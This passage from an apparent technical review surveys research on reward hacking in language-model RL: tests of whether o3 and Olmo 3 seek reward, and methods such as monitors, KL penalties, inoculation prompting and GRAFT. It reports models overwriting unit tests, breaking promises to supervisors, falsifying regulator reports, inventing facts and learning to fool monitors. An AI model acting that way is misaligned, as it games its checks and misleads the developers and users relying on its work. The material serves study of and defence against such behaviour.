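The fall in reward shows that the model was using this representation to earn part of its reward. That part may still have been deserved, because knowing what a grader expects can also help a model follow legitimate instructions. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the policy still knew about an exploit after a sound reward had nearly stopped it from using the exploit, so a probe for that knowledge would still have flagged the policy.

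Probes for awareness of a grader would miss exploits that don't involve it. For example, a policy can end every answer with "feel free" because training reinforced the phrase, without representing a judge. Even a good probe produces many false alarms when hacking is rare. If 1 percent of episodes contain a hack, and a probe flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the others, about 15 percent of the flagged episodes contain a hack.

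### Why behavior doesn't reveal the motive

A policy that passes all of these checks and solves its tasks could be trying to do what its users want or trying to satisfy the grader. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both kinds of policy produce the same answers, so data from the training tasks cannot distinguish them. The difference matters when the grader is absent or wrong.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A policy that skips difficult tests out of learned habit is hacking the reward but isn't necessarily seeking it, and a reward-seeking policy can't hack a grader that has no flaws.

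One test changes a model's beliefs and measures how its behavior changes. Researchers train two copies of a model, each on about 9,200 synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. For one copy, the documents describe a world in which the grader prefers one style of code, for example list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences are swapped. The documents never describe how a model behaves, so the copies can't simply imitate them. Both copies then write code, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

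If R₁ is the rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and R₂ the rate when the leadership does, the result is

gap = ln( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − ln( R₂ / (1 − R₂) )

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Using log odds keeps the measure useful when a rate is close to 0 or 100 percent.

The documents had to describe two authorities with conflicting wishes. In early trials, they described the wishes of only one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and used comprehensions. Another problem is that models may recognise the test when the prompt states the preferences. GPT-5.5 recognised it and submitted code in the users' style.

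The team checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority every time. On the other three task sets, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because the original model already did. The test also gave the expected result for two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to hack coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style grew from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

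### Results on o3 and Olmo 3

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while preferences among users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. Later versions are therefore less likely to have just been better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened all the gaps. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

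A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
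| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Compared with no documents, documents in which the grader rewarded completing the task barely changed the late version's rate, but documents in which the grader rewarded honesty changed it a lot. Even without documents, the late version behaved much as if it expected a reward for finishing the task by any means, and it became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The two versions differed similarly on a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

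These results come from one training run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce them with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The effect did not appear.

The two findings don't contradict each other. Olmo 3 was trained differently, and its training may not have made it reward-seeking, or the test may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and settings many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could have either explanation. They also found that models sometimes failed to apply an implanted belief that they could state correctly when asked. A positive control would help distinguish the two explanations. If the test detects reward-seeking in a copy of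 Olmo 3 deliberately trained to please graders, a null result on the original is much stronger evidence that the original isn't reward-seeking.

### Auditing a run with a rising reward

In an invented case, a policy learns to write programs. It receives 0.8 for passing the visible tests and 0.2 for using the required format, and its mean reward rises from 0.46 to 0.84 over 600 steps.

The team starts with the logs, because they are already available. The share of programs that pass the visible tests has risen from 40 to 80 percent, and the share with the right format from 70 to 100 percent. The tests account for 0.32 of the increase in reward and the format for 0.06, so formatting is a minor factor. The team also confirms that the mix of problems, the length limit and the test software did not change.

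Next, the team has three checkpoints write programs for new problems and scores the programs with the same kind of visible tests. The pass rate rises from 41 to 78 percent, almost exactly as in training, which rules out memorising as the main explanation. The team then takes 200 programs that passed from each checkpoint, one per problem, and runs hidden tests on them on a separate machine. An engineer reads every program that fails and sets aside those that failed because of a faulty test. If the visible tests never reject a correct program, accuracy is the pass rate times the share of passing programs that are correct.

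| Step | Pass rate on new problems | Accepted programs confirmed wrong, out of 200 | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 10 | 39% |
| 300 | 65% | 14 | 60% |
| 600 | 78% | 80 | 47% |

The first half of the rise was mostly learning, and the second half was exploitation. With a sample of 200, the share of wrong programs at step 600 is uncertain by about 7 points, so accuracy there is between roughly 41 and 52 percent, clearly below the level at step 300. To find the exploit, the team compares wrong programs from step 600 with programs from step 300 for the same problems. If most of the wrong programs contain the same few lines, the team can delete those lines and rerun the visible tests to see whether the lines earned the reward. Three more audits, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, would narrow the range in which the decline began from 300 steps to fewer than 40.

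If the pass rate on new problems had stayed near 41 percent, that would have suggested memorisation. If only 14 of the 200 programs at step 600 had been wrong, accuracy would have been about 73 percent, and the team could then have compared pass@k with the starting model's to see whether the policy had become more reliable or had learned new procedures. If the programs had passed the hidden tests but a reader had found many of them editing the test files, the team would have had to run the hidden tests somewhere the programs could not edit them before trusting the results.

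## Curves of methods designed to prevent reward hacking

Several training methods are designed to keep a policy from exploiting its reward. When hacks earn reward, blocking them removes one way to raise the reward curve, so the better model can have the lower curve. In the following invented example, two runs start from a model that solves 20 percent of its problems and never hacks. Every accepted answer earns a reward of 1.

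| Invented example, end of training | Plain GRPO | GRPO with protection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy reward | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Hack rate | 75% | 2% |
| True accuracy | 15% | 40% |

The unprotected run gained 0.70 in reward and lost 5 points of accuracy, while the protected run gained 0.22 in reward and 20 points of accuracy. A low reward curve doesn't prove that the protection worked, though. If a method stopped all learning, the reward would stay at 0.20 and there would be no hacks. And if the grader has no loophole, the run with the lower curve is probably worse.

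Stability-oriented variants of GRPO mostly change how far and how evenly updates move the policy. Methods designed to prevent reward hacking change which rewarded answers the policy learns from, or where in the model it stores what it learns. Two of them, inoculation prompting and GRAFT, let the policy hack during training and remove the cause afterwards. Their training curves can stay high, but these curves describe a different model from the one developers deploy.

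### A loophole that several teams have used

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended a benchmark they had released in December 2025. The policy, Qwen3-4B, solves medium and hard LeetCode problems. It earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code in the right form. The prompt includes the name of the function that runs the tests, and the policy can replace the tests with its own by defining a function with the same name.

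In the December benchmark, the untrained model tried this in 0.09 percent of its answers. With plain GRPO, it found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps. By step 200, 79 percent of its answers to test problems were hacks, and another 14 percent replaced the tests but also solved the problem.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty changes the objective to

mean reward − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried this and other methods on the LeetCode loophole. The table gives their results in percent, all measured under the same prompt. Training used that prompt too, except with inoculation prompting, which trained the model under a prompt that encouraged hacks. The last column adds right answers and hacks, because the training grader accepts both.

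| Training | Right answers | Hacks | Accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 |
| Plain GRPO | 45.4 | 49.8 | 95.2 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) | 40.7 | 0.0 | 40.7 |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 39.1 | 42.7 | 81.8 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty under another prompt | 44.2 | 0.2 | 44.4 |

Plain GRPO has by far the highest acceptance rate, and the two methods that prevented hacking have the lowest rates of the trained models. Accuracy alone would also have hidden the hacking, since plain GRPO gave correct answers most often. Its hacks apparently replaced wrong answers.

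The ordinary KL penalty stopped the hacking but also most of the learning. Accuracy stayed within three points of the starting model under all four prompts tested. The penalty probably worked by keeping the policy from finding the hack, not by outweighing the hack's reward. At a starting hack rate of 0.09 percent, a policy that always hacks could have a KL divergence as low as −ln 0.0009 = 7.0. The penalty at this weight would then be 0.35, far less than the 3 points a hack can gain, so the policy might still find the hack in a longer run.

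The method in the last row penalises changes in the policy's answers only when the prompt contains no system message (a general instruction placed before the user's question). The rewarded training uses a system message that casts the model as a programmer, so the penalty does not directly restrict what the model learns there. Hacking disappeared under that message too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes hacks less likely in general, so training has fewer to reinforce. The 3.5-point gain in accuracy over the ordinary penalty is uncertain because the standard deviation between runs of this method was 3.8 points.

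### Penalising flagged answers or dropping them

Other methods use a monitor, a program or model that flags suspected hacks during training. A penalty lowers the reward of each flagged rollout before GRPO computes the advantages:

r'_i = r_i − c · m_i

Here m_i is 1 if the monitor flags rollout i and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the size of the penalty. Screening instead drops flagged rollouts and computes the advantages from the rest. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains two right answers and two hacks, which earn 3.5 each, and four wrong answers, which earn 0.5 each. A perfect monitor would change the advantages as follows.

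| Method | Right answer | Hack | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Penalty of 3 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Screening | +1.41 | no update | −0.71 |

A penalty makes hacks less likely, while screening only stops reinforcing them. In the December benchmark, a perfect monitor kept the hacking rate near zero with a penalty and at 0.9 percent with screening. Under screening, the policy increasingly replaced the tests even when its solution was correct, and the monitor did not flag these answers because they weren't hacks. Models trained with either method solved more test problems than models trained without the loophole.

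Results varied much more with imperfect monitors. Most runs ended either with almost no hacks or with a hacking rate of 40 to 60 percent. When the team reversed a tenth of the perfect monitor's verdicts at random, the three penalty runs had an average hacking rate of 15 percent, but only one had learned to hack, which would fit a rate of 45 percent in that run and zero in the other two. Across all the monitors, hacking exceeded 20 percent in four screening runs and one penalty run. At equal monitor accuracy, screening reduced programming performance by about 2.3 points less than the penalty did.

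A short calculation explains how hacking can survive a penalty of 3 with this monitor. The monitor catches 90 percent of hacks, so a hack earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.80 on average. It also flags 10 percent of honest answers, so an honest wrong answer averages 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20. On problems that the policy can't solve, hacking still pays. To make it unprofitable there, the penalty must exceed

3 / (share of hacks flagged − share of honest answers flagged) = 3 / (0.9 − 0.1) = 3.75

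When honest attempts succeed 35 percent of the time, their average reward is about 1.25, and hacking earns less than that even with the smaller penalty. This suggests that easier problems should reduce hacking, and Wong and colleagues found that they do. Without a monitor, all ten runs hacked when the starting solve rate was 20 percent, but only six of ten did when it was 49 percent. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easier problems.

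Screening can fail when the monitor flags most of a batch. If it drops 200 of 256 rollouts and misses ten hacks, those ten make up 18 percent of the remaining rollouts instead of 4 percent of the batch. One of the December runs broke down this way.

In the December study, a penalty from a probe on the model's activations prevented hacking in all three runs. In the 2026 study, which used ten seeds and 400 steps, the model still learned to hack in most runs with a standard penalty from a probe or a judge. These runs were twice as long, and the probe was trained on other data, whereas the December probe was trained on examples of the same kind of loophole. Logging a detector's output doesn't affect the policy, but once the output is part of the reward, the policy can learn to exploit the detector, and the detector's curve is no longer independent evidence.

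A stronger penalty can reduce hacking, but one that is too strong can make the model less accurate. Penalties worth half the correctness reward failed to stop hacking, and larger ones worked better. But when the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and weighted at twice the correctness reward, 40 percent of runs ended with less than half of the starting model's accuracy.

Wong and colleagues also tested a medical chat task in which agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis earned half credit. A stronger judge, a lower flagging threshold and easier questions reduced the rate of such answers by 23 points, to the level of training without the loophole, with no loss of performance. In a third task, writing biographies, the policy earned reward by inventing facts. A similarly improved judge reduced this by 86 points, but an improved probe reduced it by only 9. The researchers conclude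 that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

### Prompts that permit the hack

Inoculation prompting changes the prompt and leaves the reward unchanged. During training, developers add an instruction that permits or requests the hack, and they remove it afterwards. The update for an answer y to a problem x therefore changes log π(y | instruction, x) instead of log π(y | x). Ideally, the policy associates the hack with the instruction and behaves normally without it. Anthropic has trained both Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 with the technique, according to company risk reports that *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites.

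The training curve of such a run can be misleading. Khalifa and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the Countdown-Code puzzles with an instruction that users would never give. They saw hacking rates near 100 percent during training, but almost no hacking after they removed the instruction. The proxy reward must have been close to its maximum during training, but it reflected the models' behavior under that instruction.

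A low hacking rate after training can also mean that the policy barely changed. If the instruction makes every answer in a group a successful hack, the group gives GRPO no learning signal. Only the policy's accuracy at solving the puzzles without hacking would show whether it had learned the task.

The technique works less well on the LeetCode loophole. After Zhao and colleagues removed the instruction, the policies still hacked in an average of 23 to 45 percent of answers, depending on the prompt. The 23 percent average had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs. On the December benchmark, some runs hacked little after training, while others had learned the hack almost completely. The instruction that best prevented hacking also reduced programming performance the most.

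### Discounting answers that resemble shortcuts

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, ran the experiment behind the rebound that Gupta and Joshi describe. They gave Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B a similar LeetCode loophole. In the first 10 steps, many answers replaced the tests with ones that the model's own solutions failed. From about step 10 to step 25, the policy mostly tried to solve the problems honestly and seldom succeeded. It then went back to replacing the tests, now with ones that could not fail. The pattern appeared with all five seeds for both models. A developer who checked at step 20 would have seen hacking attempts decline and might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

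To test whether models return to hacking because they lack honest reward, Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. The limit ranged from 50 down to 10 of the 256 answers per step. The lower the limit, the earlier hacking returned. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to hacking, although Llama did.

Their remedy uses the model's activations to find answers that resemble shortcuts. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, one describing a shortcut and the other honest work, and averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs. This gives a direction d. Each answer gets a score h_i · d, where h_i is its activations, and the program standardises the scores within the group to get z_i. (The paper says that h_i comes from the last token of the prompt, but that would be the same for every answer in a group, so the scores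 presumably come from the answers.) When z_i is above zero, the reward becomes

r'_i = r_i · (1 − α · σ(z_i))

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. GRPO then computes the advantages from the changed rewards.

This adjustment, which Wu and Tang call a discount, is a penalty at their chosen value of α = 2. The reward for a hack with z = 1 falls from 3.5 to −1.62. With α = 1, it would fall to 0.94, still more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer with a low score. This may be why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 84.0 percent with α = 1 and only 24.9 percent with α = 2. The penalty also applies to right answers with above-average scores. The reward for one with z = 0.5 falls from 3.5 to −0.86.

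| Training of Phi-4-mini | Hack rate | pass@1 on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no protection | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Loophole, penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Loophole, shortcut discount | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| No loophole, no protection | 2.5% | 15.2% |

The team measured hacking with the loophole open and pass@1 with it closed, so hacks could not inflate pass@1. The method recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to hacking, although a quarter of the answers were still hacks. In an environment without the loophole, the method lowered pass@1 only slightly, from 15.2 percent to 15.0.

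Wu and Tang chose α by looking at results for Phi-4-mini, so the figures for that model may be too favorable. The same value also reduced hacking from 78.9 to 15.1 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and from 79.0 to 18.1 percent in Qwen3-4B. All of these runs included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which was evidently too weak to prevent hacking by itself.

### Restricting updates to trusted directions

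Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict how the weights can move. They first train the model for a few steps on clean, supervised examples. For each weight matrix, a singular value decomposition then finds the K output directions in which these steps changed the matrix most. During reinforcement fine-tuning, the program replaces the gradient G with

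G' = U Λ Uᵀ G

The columns of U are the K trusted directions, and Λ gives more weight to those that changed most in clean training. The projection discards the rest of the gradient, including any part that would teach a hack through other directions.

The motivation is that clean runs keep moving in much the same direction, while hacking runs turn away from it. Between steps 20 and 80, the similarity of the main direction averaged about 0.8 in a clean run and about 0.2 lower in a hacking run.

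Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 maths problems with a loophole in the prompt. The proxy reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps under plain reinforcement learning, but rose much more slowly with the projection. The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole.

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
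| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Two other methods, which smooth the optimisation without restricting its direction, also ended at zero after two passes. However, the table stops at a point that favours the projection. Two passes come to about 190 steps with the paper's batch sizes, and the runs with five and ten directions resisted hacking only until about step 200. The run with one direction resisted it for all 400 steps. The projection also uses clean examples, so a fair comparison would give them to the other methods too. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary and do not report how much results vary between seeds.

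### GRAFT: learning the hack in removable parameters

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, introduced GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning. It uses a monitor without changing any rewards. The program freezes the original model and adds two small groups of neurons, called adapters, to every layer. The "retain" adapter should learn the task, and the "forget" adapter should absorb the hacks. Both are active while the policy generates answers to the training problems. Their updates are

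retain adapter: sum over unflagged rollouts

forget adapter: sum over unflagged rollouts + 2 · sum over flagged rollouts

After training, developers delete the forget adapter. The factor of 2 makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter, so that flagging a hack doesn't act as a hidden penalty. GRAFT also leaves flagged rollouts out of the baseline. In the group of eight above, right answers and hacks would each have an advantage of +1.33, and wrong answers −0.67. Training thus reinforces the hacks as strongly as the right answers, but only in the forget adapter.

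In its main form, GRAFT also trains the model, without the forget adapter, on separate tasks that have no loophole. This helps the model work properly once the adapter is removed.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Countdown-Code with Qwen3-8B, which had a hacking rate of 4.7 percent after preparatory training. Their monitor caught every hack that replaced the test with a trivial one but missed all other kinds. A penalty eliminated the hacks the monitor could detect, but the policy then used another kind in about 26 percent of its answers. With GRAFT, the policy hacked in up to 38 percent of answers during training, but removing the forget adapter cut the rate to 1.6 percent, averaged over eight seeds. Accuracy on puzzles that rule out hacking was 16 to 19 points higher than before training, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. When both adapters learned from every rollout,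 removing one left a hacking rate of about 22 percent, so updating the adapters separately matters.

The kinds of hack the monitor missed did not spread during GRAFT training, probably because the policy already earned its reward through the visible kind and gained nothing by trying others.

The study also shows how a developer can choose the wrong model. Ward and colleagues scored the runs without GRAFT by proxy reward minus twice the rate of detected hacks, a score that a developer could compute without knowing the true reward. The highest-scoring run, which was trained with a penalty, hacked in 28 percent of its answers, and the monitor detected none or almost none of those hacks.

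GRAFT doesn't always work. In six simple tasks with a model of 135 million parameters, it led to less hacking than penalties or screening, but task performance was often lower than with penalties. In one version of a sorting task, the policy eventually hacked on every prompt, which left no right answers to learn from. In an addition task, swapping the hacks the monitor could detect with those it couldn't led to a hacking rate of about 60 percent after removal. Inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on Countdown-Code when only half the prompts allowed hacks. In their post *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note that the experiments cover only small models and simple monitors.

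### What a fair evaluation must report

Penalties and filtering can change the plotted mean even when the policy stays the same, so an evaluation should show the proxy reward before any penalty, averaged over all rollouts, including those the method drops.

The hacking rate should be measured with the loophole open and accuracy with it closed, as in Wu and Tang's study. Both should be measured on the model as users will get it, without the special prompt or the extra adapter. The check for hacks must also cover kinds that the training monitor misses.

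These numbers are hard to interpret without four reference points: the starting model, plain training with the loophole, plain training without the loophole, and the protective method without the loophole. The last one shows how much the method reduces performance when there is no loophole to exploit.

As in any comparison of training methods, researchers should report each seed separately and give every method the same tuning budget. When comparing methods designed to prevent reward hacking, they should also choose settings using only information a developer would have, and list any clean examples or labelled hacks that one method received and the others did not.

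Finally, the run has to continue well past the step at which a model trained without the method begins to hack. Otherwise, a method that only delays hacking looks the same as one that prevents it.
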